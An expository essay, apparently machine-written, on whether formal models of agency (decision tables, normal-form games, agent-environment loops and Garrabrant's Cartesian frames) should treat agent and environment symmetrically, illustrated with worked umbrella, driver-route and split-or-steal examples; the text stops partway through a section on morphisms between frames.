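# Whether agent and environment should be treated symmetrically in formal models of agency

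## The question and the models it concerns

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of a situation in which something acts. It divides the situation into an *agent*, whose options or behaviour are under study, and an *environment*, which is everything else in the model and may include other agents. Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) all make this division, but they differ in what they put on each side. In some models the agent and the environment have the same definition, so swapping them gives a model of the same kind. Other models give choice, belief, preference or computing power to only one side. The question is whether a model of agency should treat the two sides alike.

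### Agent, environment and possible world

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of a person who leaves the house with or without an umbrella, when it may be rainy or sunny. The person is the agent and the weather is the environment. The agent's *options* are carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home. Rain and sun are the environment's options only in the sense that they are the ways the environment can be, which doesn't require the weather to choose between them.

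A *possible world* is one way for everything in the model to turn out. Here there are four, one for each combination of umbrella or no umbrella with rain or sun. A function takes one option from the agent and one from the environment and returns a world. The modeller chooses how much detail a world contains. In an example from *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) about Amy's lunch, one set of worlds may distinguish the sandwich from the spaghetti but ignore the colour of her socks, while a finer set distinguishes the socks as well.

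Now suppose the person looks out of the window before deciding. She then chooses a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history. Here the history is just the sight of rain or sun, and there are four such policies.

| Policy | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
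| Carry only in sun | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |

The table has eight cells but only four worlds, because different policies can lead to the same world. Garrabrant points out that the other two policies could serve as the basic options just as well as the more obvious pair, "always" and "never". If the basic choice is between matching the rain and matching the sun, then "always carry" is a conditional policy: match the rain when it rains and match the sun when it shines. An option in such a table may therefore be a single act or a whole policy, and the mathematics is the same.

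### Three kinds of model

The *normal-form game* is the model in which both sides are players. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) first defines a game-frame, which consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. Adding each player's ranking of the outcomes turns the frame into a game. A two-player game can be written as a table, with one player's strategies as rows, the other's as columns, and a payoff for each player in every cell. In Bonanno's opening chapters, payoffs show only the order of a player's preferences, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and not how strong those preferences are.

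A *decision table* looks much the same but has a single chooser. Thoma's example in *Decision Theory* is the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. The rows are the acts open to the agent, and the cells hold outcomes. The columns are states of the world, conditions outside the agent's control that matter to what she should do, in this case whether the boat is seaworthy. Thoma supposes that life on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, life on a leaky one 20, and staying at home 100 either way. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, the expected utility of going is half of 200 plus half of 20, or 110, so the agent should go. The utilities and probabilities are all the agent's, and the boat appears in the table only as the two states.

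Whether a table represents a game or a decision problem thus depends on what its columns stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes the two by where outcomes come from. Decision theory treats outcomes as "moves of nature", while game theory treats them as the product of several deliberating agents. If the columns of the umbrella table stood for the choices of a neighbour with a garden hose instead of the weather, the table would need a second set of payoffs, and the neighbour's reasoning would matter.

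The *agent-environment loop* adds time, which neither table represents. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from an *interface*, a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, each with at least two members. The agent emits actions and the environment emits observations, taking turns for any number of steps, and either can go first. Each side follows a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for its next move. The basic loop includes no reward or preferences. Its definition also allows some odd environments, such as one where leaving an umbrella at home causes rain.

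The number of policies in a loop grows quickly. If the umbrella case runs for two mornings, a policy must specify an action for each of two possible histories on the first morning and eight on the second, when the history includes yesterday's weather, yesterday's decision and today's weather. With two possible actions after each of these ten histories, there are 1,024 policies, not counting those that choose at random. One could still list them all as the rows of a single table. Garrabrant notes that this is how game theorists convert a sequential game into normal form, with the policies of the original game as the strategies in the table. The tables and the loop are therefore comparable, and a question about the symmetry of one can also be asked about the other.

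### Three things called symmetry

The word "symmetric" has at least three uses in this area, and they are easily confused. A kind of model has *formal symmetry* if swapping the two sides of any model of that kind yields another model of the same kind. People read a model with *interpretive symmetry* when they ascribe the same things, such as choice, preference and belief, to both sides. A *symmetric game* is an individual game that stays the same when its players change places. Only "symmetric game" is a standard term of game theory. The other two are working labels for the comparison that follows.

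Bonanno gives an example from a British television show in which Sarah and Steven each secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Suppose first that each cares only about his or her own winnings. In each cell, the first number is Sarah's payoff and the second is Steven's.

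| Both selfish | Steven splits | Steven steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarah splits** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Sarah steals** | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |

This game is symmetric. Either player gets 4 for stealing when the other splits and 2 for splitting when the other steals, so someone who saw only the payoffs could not tell which player was Sarah.

Suppose instead that Sarah is fair-minded and also wishes Steven well. She likes the even split best, and if she goes home with nothing, she would rather Steven got the money than the television company kept it. Steven's preferences are the same as before.

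| Sarah fair-minded | Steven splits | Steven steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarah splits** | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Sarah steals** | 3, 2 | 1, 2 |

The game is no longer symmetric. Sarah ranks mutual splitting first, while Steven ranks it below stealing from her. Because the rankings themselves differ, renumbering the payoffs cannot restore the symmetry. The difference also affects what they should do. Bonanno argues that a rational Sarah steals in the first game and splits in the second.

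The asymmetry in the second table lies in what Sarah and Steven happen to want, but their formal roles are still symmetric. If we put Steven on the rows and Sarah on the columns, and reverse the two numbers in each cell, we get a different table that is still a normal-form game. This is because the definition of a game gives each player only a strategy set and a ranking of outcomes.

Interpretive symmetry is separate from symmetry in the definition of a game. Sarah and Steven are interpreted symmetrically, since both deliberate and have wishes. Other fields use the same definition but interpret the players differently. Bonanno observes that in evolutionary biology the players are organisms that do not think, and in computer science they are artificial agents. The definition would also allow a modeller to ascribe deliberation to one player and a mere disposition to the other.

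### Three answers

One answer is to build symmetry into the definition. Garrabrant remarks that people do not normally think of agent and environment as symmetrical in the way that two players are, and he makes that symmetry central to his own models, called Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of agent options, a set of environment options and a function from pairs of options to worlds, and every frame has a dual in which the two sides are swapped. Abel and colleagues find the same symmetry in the loop between agent and environment, where exchanging the set of actions for the set of observations turns every agent into an environment. Symmetry is attractive partly because any concept defined for one side, and any theorem about it, also applies to the other.

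The opposite answer is that agency consists in an asymmetry. On this view, what makes something an agent is a relation it has to its environment that the environment does not have to it. A definition or model that lets agent and environment trade places may be convenient, but it does not capture agency, because it treats the person carrying the umbrella and the weather as the same kind of thing.

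A middle position is that the mathematics may be symmetric even though its interpretation is not. Garrabrant's essay already contains much of the basis for this position. Garrabrant first describes a function that combines a choice from the agent with a choice from the environment, which sounds symmetric. But Garrabrant's most basic assumption is that an agent can choose freely among its options, while the environment is offered as a representation of the agent's uncertainty. Garrabrant also calls the idea of an environment with a utility function "a bit weird". Yet the formalism represents both agent and environment as plain sets and does not distinguish them.

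The drawback of this middle position is that an asymmetry found only in the commentary cannot serve as a premise in a proof. If a derivation depends on the difference between agent and environment, that difference will have to be added to the definitions, and the dispute with the second answer is then about which difference to add. If no derivation ever depends on it, defenders of built-in symmetry can reasonably ask what purpose the commentary serves.

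### Why the answer matters

The answer determines which concepts one may apply to the environment, such as control. In the umbrella case without the window, the person can determine whether the umbrella goes out, whatever the weather does. By the same test, the weather can determine whether it rains, whatever the person does. A symmetric definition therefore implies that the weather controls the rain, in the technical sense of "control". Those who favor symmetry will probably not mind, but those who think that control belongs to agents will see this as a sign that the definition is too weak.

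Applying the same concepts to agent and environment can be useful. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations, and *plasticity* measures how much its observations can influence its later actions. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment. This theorem could not be stated if only agents had empowerment. Preference is harder to treat symmetrically. Transposing Thoma's table puts the boat on the rows but does not specify the boat's preferences, and without utilities of its own, the boat has no expected utility to maximise.

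The answer also bears on whether a part of the world can be moved from the agent to the environment, or the reverse. Modellers do move such parts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto assign the computation of reward to the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, and they warn that an agent in their sense is not the same as a whole animal or robot. Their boundary depends on what the agent controls, so it may run through the inside of a machine. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs in which some step processes the data before the learner itself receives them. That step can be counted as part of the agent or of the environment, and the choice affects the value functions, which give the reward to expect from a situation onwards.

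Suppose the umbrella-carrier consults a forecast on her phone. A modeller could put the phone in the environment, as a source of observations, or in the agent, as part of how she decides. If both sides of the model are only sets of options, moving the phone from one side to the other just means grouping its possible states with the weather's or with hers. If the agent's side must also have beliefs and preferences, a modeller who puts the phone there has to say whether it has any of its own and, if so, how they combine with hers.

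## Games and decision tables: the other side as a player or as nature

A game specifies payoffs for both sides, but a decision table specifies them for only one, so a modeller who uses a decision table needs some other way to say which column to expect.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example that fits either description. A driver can take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun. In sun, the seaside road gets her there on time with a good view. Cloud hides the view, and rain hides it and makes her late. The highway gets her there on time in any weather. A number for each outcome represents how much she likes it.

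| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table leaves open what determines the column, and the driver's best choice depends on it.

### The driver table read three ways

Suppose an adversary picks the column and wants the driver's payoff to be as low as possible. This is a *zero-sum* game, in which the adversary's payoff in every cell is the negative of hers. The seaside road guarantees her only 1, while the highway guarantees her 5. The adversary can limit her to 5 by choosing rain or cloud, since neither column contains a higher number. The value of the game is therefore 5, and she should take the highway. Tossing a coin between the roads doesn't help her, because any chance of taking the seaside road lowers her expected payoff in rain.

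Now let the column be the actual weather, with a probability of 0.2 for rain, 0.2 for cloud and 0.6 for sun. The expected utility of the seaside road is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4, against 5 for the highway, so she should take the seaside road. It is worth 4 less than the highway in rain and 2 more in sun, so it is the better choice whenever sun is more than twice as likely as rain. This calculation depends on the sizes of the utilities, whereas only their order mattered against the adversary. If a sunny drive by the sea were worth 5.5 instead of 7, she would rank the outcomes as before, but the expected utility of the seaside road would fall to 4.5 and she should take the highway.

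Finally, suppose a friend picks the column and receives the same payoff as the driver in every cell. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Seaside road with sun is an equilibrium that gives both players 7. Highway with rain is also an equilibrium, because the driver would fall from 5 to 1 if she switched roads, and the friend can't improve on 5 while she stays on the highway. Highway with cloud is an equilibrium for similar reasons. A friend who saw any chance of her taking the seaside road would choose sun, which is never worse for the two of them and sometimes better. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't require the friend to see such a chance, so shared interests alone don't guarantee a payoff of 7.

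Economists call the reading with weather a *game against nature*. Sugden (1991) observes that the classic presentations of expected utility theory take this form. Nature has moves but no payoffs, so the driver cannot predict its move by asking what would be best for it. In the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, the agent uses its own probabilities for nature's moves instead. Abraham Wald, also a statistician, proposed a rule that needs no probabilities: choose the act whose worst outcome is best. The mathematician John Milnor compared several such rules in "Games Against Nature" (1954).

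On the driver table, Wald's rule gives the highway by the same calculation as in the game against an adversary. But a real adversary has a reason to choose rain, while the weather has none. The worst-case rule thus treats nature as if its payoffs were opposed to the driver's, though someone may adopt the rule out of caution without believing this. Two other rules that Milnor considered also lead to the highway. If the driver gives the three kinds of weather equal probability, the seaside road is worth about 4.3. If she follows Savage's rule, she minimises her greatest possible regret, which is 4 for the seaside road (in rain) and 2 for the highway (in sun).

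Nature can also appear in a game with several players. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, notes that the standard representation of a game played over time includes moves by "chance" or "nature", and that each of nature's alternatives has one probability, shared by all the players. Such a game is formally symmetric between its players, but not between the players and nature, because nature has no payoffs.

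### Whether an opponent's move is one more uncertain event

If probabilities can replace the payoffs that nature lacks, they might also replace a human opponent's payoffs. Aumann describes a "Bayesian" view, in which one can assign a probability to anything, including another player's choice of strategy. He also describes a "game-theoretic" view, which reserves probabilities for events that no rational decision maker controls and uses an equilibrium concept for the rest.

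Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, took the Bayesian side. Levi (1998) summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. On their view, a player should maximise expected utility given how probable she thinks the other players' moves are, and no norm of Bayesian rationality dictates how she should arrive at those probabilities. What the others want, whether they are rational, and whether they think her rational are all empirical questions. Players can be rational in this sense without ending up in a Nash equilibrium.

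The driver's calculation is therefore the same whether a person or the weather determines the column. She should take the seaside road if she thinks sun is more than twice as likely as rain. Kadane and Larkey accordingly held that several distinctions important in conventional game theory, such as that between zero-sum and other games, appear unimportant on the subjective view. They thought the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly mattered more than game theorists had supposed. This makes sense if the task is to predict the opponent, since repeated play provides evidence.

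Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. The solution concepts of game theory are attempts to define rational action precisely under those conditions. Harsanyi added that these concepts can help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are less than fully rational.

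The driver table illustrates Harsanyi's point. If the driver knows that a rational adversary picks the column, a probability of 0.6 for sun is hard to defend, because sun is never better for the adversary than rain and is worse if the driver takes the seaside road. Kadane and Larkey could accept that a driver with evidence of the adversary's rationality would lower her probability for sun. The two sides could therefore agree about what this driver should do and still disagree about whether mutual rationality restricts a player's probabilities in principle or only when she happens to know of it.

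The difference matters more when each player's best move depends on what the other expects. Aumann objected that Kadane and Larkey ignored a rational player's need to consider how the others reason about him. Aumann's paper also uses a zero-sum game to show what can happen if players' beliefs are unrestricted. The column player pays the row player the number in the cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
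|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee at least 1 by playing Top, and the column player can avoid losing more than 1 by playing Left. But suppose the row player intends to play Middle and believes the column player will play Centre with probability 2/3 and Right with probability 1/3. Middle then has an expected payoff of 6 − 3 = 3, while Top has only 2. Suppose also that the column player intends to play Centre and believes the row player will play Bottom with probability 2/3 and Middle with probability 1/3. Centre then has an expected payoff of 3 for the column player, while Left has only 2. Both players are maximising expected utility given their own beliefs, and both expect to win 3, even though the game is zero-sum.

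Kadane and Larkey's standard does not rule this out. Aumann considers such beliefs logically consistent but thinks they hide the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse. He excludes them by assuming a *common prior*, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. He proves that if it is also common knowledge that every player maximises expected utility, their strategies form a *correlated equilibrium*, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on related signals. The proof treats each player's own choice as an event with a probability, which is itself controversial.

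Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, try to answer Kadane and Larkey without assuming a common prior. They treat a game as a joint decision problem and introduce an outside observer who bets with the players. A player who chooses one strategy over another shows that he would accept a bet that pays the difference between their payoffs. In Aumann's game, a row player who chooses Middle over Top would accept a bet that wins 7 if the column is Centre and loses 11 if it is Right. A column player who chooses Centre over Left would accept a bet that wins 7 if the row is Bottom and loses 11 if it is Middle. The bets for Bottom and Right have the same amounts, with the winning and losing cases reversed.

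In each of the four cells where both players hoped to win 3, one player's bet wins 7 and the other's loses 11. An observer who takes the other side of both bets therefore collects 4 from the pair, and she loses nothing in the remaining cells. Nau and McCardle call an outcome *jointly coherent* if no observer can exploit the players as a group in this way. They prove that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Players who avoid being exploited thus act as if they had a common prior, although Nau and McCardle don't assume one.

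How convincing this is depends on whether a loss to the pair counts against the rationality of the individuals in it. Neither player has accepted a bet they expect to lose, and a strict Bayesian can say that rationality requires no more. Spohn (1982) argued from such a position in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, and judged even Harsanyi's Bayesian version of game theory "still more game theoretic than decision theoretic in spirit".

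Later work in risk analysis adds detail about the opponent to the one-sided model. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes a method in which the analyst works through the problem from the opponent's side and assigns her own probabilities to whatever she doesn't know, such as the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources. Suppose the driver thinks that whoever chooses the column is hostile with probability 0.2, friendly with probability 0.6, and otherwise indifferent and sure to pick cloud. A hostile chooser who allows for the seaside road picks rain and a friendly one picks sun, so she arrives at the earlier probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and again at 5.4 for the seaside road. She has used the information that Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of discarding, but the opponent's payoffs enter the model only through her beliefs about them.

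The one-sided approach also needs fewer inputs because it solves the problem for only one player. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a basic game in which n players move simultaneously requires n − 1 probability distributions under adversarial risk analysis, one for each opponent, and n(n − 1) under Bayesian game theory. With five players, that is 4 distributions compared with 20.

On Kadane and Larkey's view, a two-player game becomes two decision tables, and each person is the agent in one and part of the environment in the other. Each table includes only its own agent's payoffs, so neither is a symmetric model. The interpretation is still symmetric because both people take both roles, so treating the opponent as part of the environment does not imply that the opponent is a lesser kind of thing than the agent.

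### An environment that runs from hostile to friendly

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) puts the three readings of the driver table (adversary, chance and friend) on a single scale. Ortega and Legg, who work in machine learning, want an artificial agent to be able to tell from data whether its environment is helping or hindering it. They point out that game theory gives "adversary" a clear meaning in zero-sum games but offers little help in defining "friendly" and "indifferent".

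They start from the idea that a hostile or friendly environment reacts to the agent's strategy, as if it had spied on the agent, while an indifferent one does not. They illustrate this with *bandits*, gambling machines with several arms. In each of 1,000 rounds, a two-armed bandit hides a reward behind one arm and the agent pulls an arm. The agent either chooses at random each time or follows a fixed rule that pulls each arm exactly 500 times. Both strategies use each arm about half the time, and an indifferent bandit paid about the same for both. A friendly bandit paid more for the predictable fixed rule than for random choice, and two hostile bandits paid less for it.

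In the formal model, X is the agent's action, Z the environment's, and U(X, Z) the agent's utility. Each side has a starting strategy Q and ends up playing a strategy P. The objective is

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

The first term is the agent's expected utility. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from Q. The parameters α and β set how strongly the agent and the environment can react. Ortega and Legg take α to be zero or positive, and the agent chooses P(X) to maximise J. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J, and if β is negative, it minimises J. The environment's best response is to multiply the starting probability of each of its actions z by exp(βU(z)) and rescale the results to sum to one. Here U(z) is the agent's expected utility if the environment plays z. When β is zero, the environment keeps its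 starting strategy.

For example, suppose that in the driver table the environment starts from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the driver always takes the seaside road.

| β | Rain | Cloud | Sun | Expected utility of the seaside road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (hostile) | 0.975 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.11 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 5.40 |
| 1 (friendly) | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.956 | 6.91 |

The highway is worth 5 in every row, because its payoff doesn't depend on the weather and gives the environment nothing to exploit.

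When β is −1, a driver who can react without limit would instead mix the two roads. If she always took the highway, the environment would keep its starting probabilities, which favour the seaside road. If she always took the seaside road, it would nearly always rain. In equilibrium she takes the seaside road about 7 per cent of the time, just often enough to make sun exactly twice as likely as rain. As β becomes more negative, this share falls towards zero, and the model approaches the game against an outright adversary, in which she takes the highway. With any positive β she takes the seaside road. The highway equilibrium found in the game with a friend disappears because the environment's starting strategy already favours the seaside road. It would return if the starting strategy made rain likely enough.

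Ortega and Legg claim that their analysis has an "agent/environment symmetry." If we take the bandit's place and ask how to play against the agent, they argue, an agent that fails to react will look indifferent to us, and one that reacts well will look friendly or hostile depending on what we want. The formula supports this claim, because exchanging X with Z and α with β, and transposing the table of utilities, gives an objective of the same form. If the environment is hostile, the exchange gives the agent a negative parameter. Reversing the signs of U and both parameters makes the agent's parameter positive again, and the objective then describes an agent with the opposite utilities facing a hostile environment.

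However, the symmetry limits what the model can represent, because both sides share a single utility function. The environment can favour the agent's payoffs, oppose them or be indifferent to them, but it has no other payoffs. In Bonanno's example of the selfish Sarah and Steven, Steven's preferences are neither the same as Sarah's nor the reverse, so no value of β can represent him, though a normal-form game can.

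### Acts and states as functions of each other

Leaving aside payoffs and probabilities, one may ask whether the acts and states in a decision table have the same standing. Decision theorists have defined each in terms of the other. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage took states and outcomes as given and defined an act as a function from states to outcomes. The seaside road, for instance, is the function that assigns 1 to rain, 5 to cloud and 7 to sun. Two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act. The theory concerns one person's choices, and Aumann remarks that, as far as he knew, Savage never dealt formally with more than one decision maker at a time.

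Savage's theory derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. This requires preferences over far more acts than anyone could perform, and in the theory's usual form, over every function from states to outcomes. With three kinds of weather and three outcomes (1, 5 and 7), there are 3³ = 27 functions, and the driver can perform only two of them. One of the others yields 7 in rain, which means a good view in weather that hides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* report that some consider these "nonsensical acts" the main problem with Savage's result.

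One can also read the table down its columns, so that rain is the function that assigns 1 to the seaside road and 5 to the highway. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, quotes the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's remark that states lead to consequences "that depend on the course of action adopted by the individual". Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build their theory on this reading. They start with finite sets of feasible acts and outcomes, and define a state as a function from the acts to the outcomes. Once we know the state, we know what every act would lead to, and no uncertainty remains.

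For the driver, two acts and three outcomes give 3² = 9 states.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Rain, cloud and sun are states 2, 5 and 8. In the other six states, the highway has an outcome that the driver doesn't expect from it. Karni and Vierø call all nine states *conceivable*, and call *feasible* only those that the decision maker considers possible. If the driver later learns that the highway can flood, she can treat states 1, 4 and 7 as feasible without adding a new state.

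This definition makes the environment depend on what the agent can do, so the driver changes the environment's side of the model just by learning of another option. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that the driver discovers a third road, through the countryside, with a payoff of 6 in any weather. They add a row to the table and keep the same three kinds of weather. Under Karni and Vierø's definition, the new road and its new outcome raise the number of conceivable states from 9 to 4³ = 64. Each old state splits into four, according to where the countryside road leads, which accounts for 36 of the 64. In the other 28, the seaside road or the highway leads to the new outcome. Karni and Vierø's axioms require any probability given to the new possibilities to come proportionally from the old ones, which preserves the ratios between the old probabilities.

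In Savage's framework, an act is a function from states to outcomes. Nine states and three outcomes therefore give 3⁹ = 19,683 acts, including the two roads. Karni and Vierø suggest reading the additional acts as bets on the outcomes of the feasible ones. One such bet yields 7 if the highway makes the driver late and 1 otherwise. (Their own conceivable acts may return lotteries over outcomes, so there are infinitely many.) But the nine states specify outcomes only for the two roads. To treat all 19,683 acts alike, we would need states that specify an outcome for each of them. The number of such states would be 3 to the power of 19,683, which has more than 9,000 digits.

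We can prove by counting that going back and forth in this way never produces a complete table. Suppose a table has *a* acts, *s* states and *k* possible outcomes, where *k* is at least 2.

1. If every function from its states to the outcomes appears among its acts, then a is at least kˢ.
2. If every function from its acts to the outcomes appears among its states, then s is at least kᵃ.
3. For every whole number n, kⁿ is greater than n. So a ≥ kˢ > s, and s ≥ kᵃ > a.

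If there are at least two outcomes, a decision table cannot include both every function from states to outcomes as an act and every function from acts to outcomes as a state, because it would need more acts than states and more states than acts. By Cantor's theorem, the same is true of infinite tables. If there is only one outcome, a table with one act and one state already contains every function of both kinds.

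In any table, a row is a function of the columns and a column is a function of the rows, and neither has priority. The asymmetry in this part of decision theory arises when a theory requires one side to be complete, as Savage's does for acts and Karni and Vierø's does for states. If we transpose the driver's table of nine states, we get a table with nine acts and two states that contains every act in Savage's sense. Transposing a table that is complete in its acts always gives one that is complete in its states, and by the counting argument the new table is never also complete in its acts. A theory that requires completeness on one side therefore lacks formal symmetry, even if it puts no preferences or probabilities in the table.

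## Cartesian frames: symmetry built into the definition

Cartesian frames do not require either side to be complete. The rows can be any set of options, and so can the columns. Each cell contains a possible world, with no payoffs, probabilities or preferences attached.

### Why Garrabrant starts from two plain sets

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* opens by criticizing earlier models of agency for treating agent and environment as "primitives with a simple, stable input-output relation" and for assuming one way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant has in mind models such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learner, which exchanges actions and observations with a world that does not contain it. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, and one can often draw the boundary around it in more than one place.

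Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation. Depending on the level of description, the agent can be the whole firm or just the sales department, whose environment then includes the finance department. A personal assistant might be a *subagent* (roughly, an agent within a larger one) of both the firm and the sales department, but not of the finance department. Each frame still divides the world into agent and environment, but it is only one of many possible divisions of the same set of worlds.

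A finance department may be the agent in one frame and part of the environment in another, which is a reason to represent agent and environment with the same kind of object. Garrabrant does this by reducing the agent to a set of options, a form that also works for the environment. The agent in a frame has no built-in inputs or outputs, need not persist over time and has no utility function. Garrabrant hopes to recover versions of inputs, outputs and time from the pattern of worlds in the frame's table.

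However, the boundary between two different things can move, as a coastline does with the tide. So a movable boundary between agent and environment shows only that a part which changes sides needs a description that works on both. A modeller could accept this and still insist that an agent as a whole must have something its environment lacks. The case for frames therefore rests largely on how much modellers can do with them without adding any such feature.

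### The definition and the dual

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · is a function from A × E to W. The world a · e results from agent option a and environment option e. A and E may each be infinite or empty.

In the umbrella case without the window, A contains "umbrella" and "none", E contains "rain" and "sun", and W contains four worlds.

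| Umbrella frame | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **None** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

The *dual* of a frame swaps the two sets, giving C\* = (E, A, ⋆), where e ⋆ a = a · e. The dual of the umbrella frame has the weather on the rows.

| Dual of the umbrella frame | Umbrella | None |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in rain |
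| **Sun** | umbrella in sun | no umbrella in sun |

Each pair of options still leads to the same world. Unlike the payoffs in a normal-form game, a world belongs to neither side, so the cells contain no numbers to reverse. A Cartesian frame is thus close to Bonanno's game-frame for two players.

Swapping twice restores the original, so (C\*)\* = C. The umbrella frame isn't its own dual, because its first row contains both worlds with an umbrella and neither row of the transposed table does. A frame is its own dual if, for example, two people can each offer a hand or keep it back, and worlds differ only in whether they shake hands.

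| Handshake frame | Offer | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | handshake | no handshake |
| **Keep back** | no handshake | no handshake |

This table equals its transpose, so it is the counterpart of a symmetric game. Formal symmetry requires only that the dual of every frame is also a frame.

The dual also changes what the options mean. Garrabrant notes that if the environment's options represent the agent's uncertainty, the dual swaps choices and uncertainties, so "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" The swap is mathematically valid, but that doesn't explain what it would mean for the weather, for example, to face a choice.

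### The bystander and the all-powerful agent

The same four worlds can make up two much more lopsided frames. In one, the agent has only one option, and the environment determines both the weather and whether anyone has an umbrella.

| Bystander frame | Environment option 1 | Environment option 2 | Environment option 3 | Environment option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only agent option** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun | no umbrella in sun |

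In the other frame, the agent is all-powerful. Garrabrant describes this agent as the umbrella frame's agent and environment taken together. It chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, and its environment has only one option.

| All-powerful frame | Only environment option |
|---|---|
| **Agent option 1** | umbrella in rain |
| **Agent option 2** | no umbrella in rain |
| **Agent option 3** | umbrella in sun |
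| **Agent option 4** | no umbrella in sun |

Each table is the transpose of the other, so the two frames are duals. The least and most powerful agents one can define on these worlds therefore come from the same table, with agent and environment swapped. After the swap, everything other than the bystander is the agent, and the bystander is an environment that still never affects the outcome.

The definition requires only that the agent be a set, so it can't exclude rain and an umbrella, even if someone objects that together they aren't an agent, let alone an all-powerful one. Excluding them would require a condition that the combination fails, imposed on the agent but not the environment. The class of frames would then no longer contain the dual of every frame in it.

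### Morphisms: agents forward, environments backward

Any definition based on a pair of sets would allow the two sides of a single table to be swapped. A stronger symmetry concerns the relations between frames. The basic relation is a *morphism*, which lets the agent of one frame interact with the environment of another.

Take two frames over the same worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

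a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and every f in F.

Suppose the agent of C has chosen a and meets an environment option f from D. Neither table has a cell for this pair, since a is a row of C and f is a column of D. There are two ways to find a cell for the pair.

1. Use g to translate a into a row of D, and look up g(a) ⋆ f in that table.
2. Use h to translate f into a column of C, and look up a · h(f) in that table.

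The condition requires both pairings to give the same world, which is why the functions run in opposite directions. The agent's option comes from C and needs a counterpart in D, while the environment's option comes from D and needs a counterpart in C. If both functions ran from C to D, they could match the cells of C with cells of D, but they might not cover some of the environment options the agent would face in D.

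Garrabrant and colleagues give a simple example, a morphism from the driver's old frame to the one she has after discovering a countryside road. In this morphism, g sends each old road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. The condition holds because every old row appears unchanged in the new table. They also describe the reverse, in which the driver with three roads commits to avoiding the countryside and returns to the smaller frame.

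One can read a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. D's agent can imitate anything C's agent does, and every environment it faces corresponds to one that C's agent faces. An agent can become stronger in this sense by gaining options or by facing an environment with fewer options.

The frames on the umbrella worlds form a ladder:

bystander → carrier without a window → carrier with a window → all-powerful agent

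The first arrow sends the bystander's only option to "umbrella", rain to the environment option that yields an umbrella in rain, and sun to the one that yields an umbrella in sun. The second arrow sends "umbrella" to "always carry" and "none" to "never carry", and leaves the weather as it is. The third arrow sends the all-powerful agent's only environment option to rain, and each of the carrier's four policies to the world it produces in rain.

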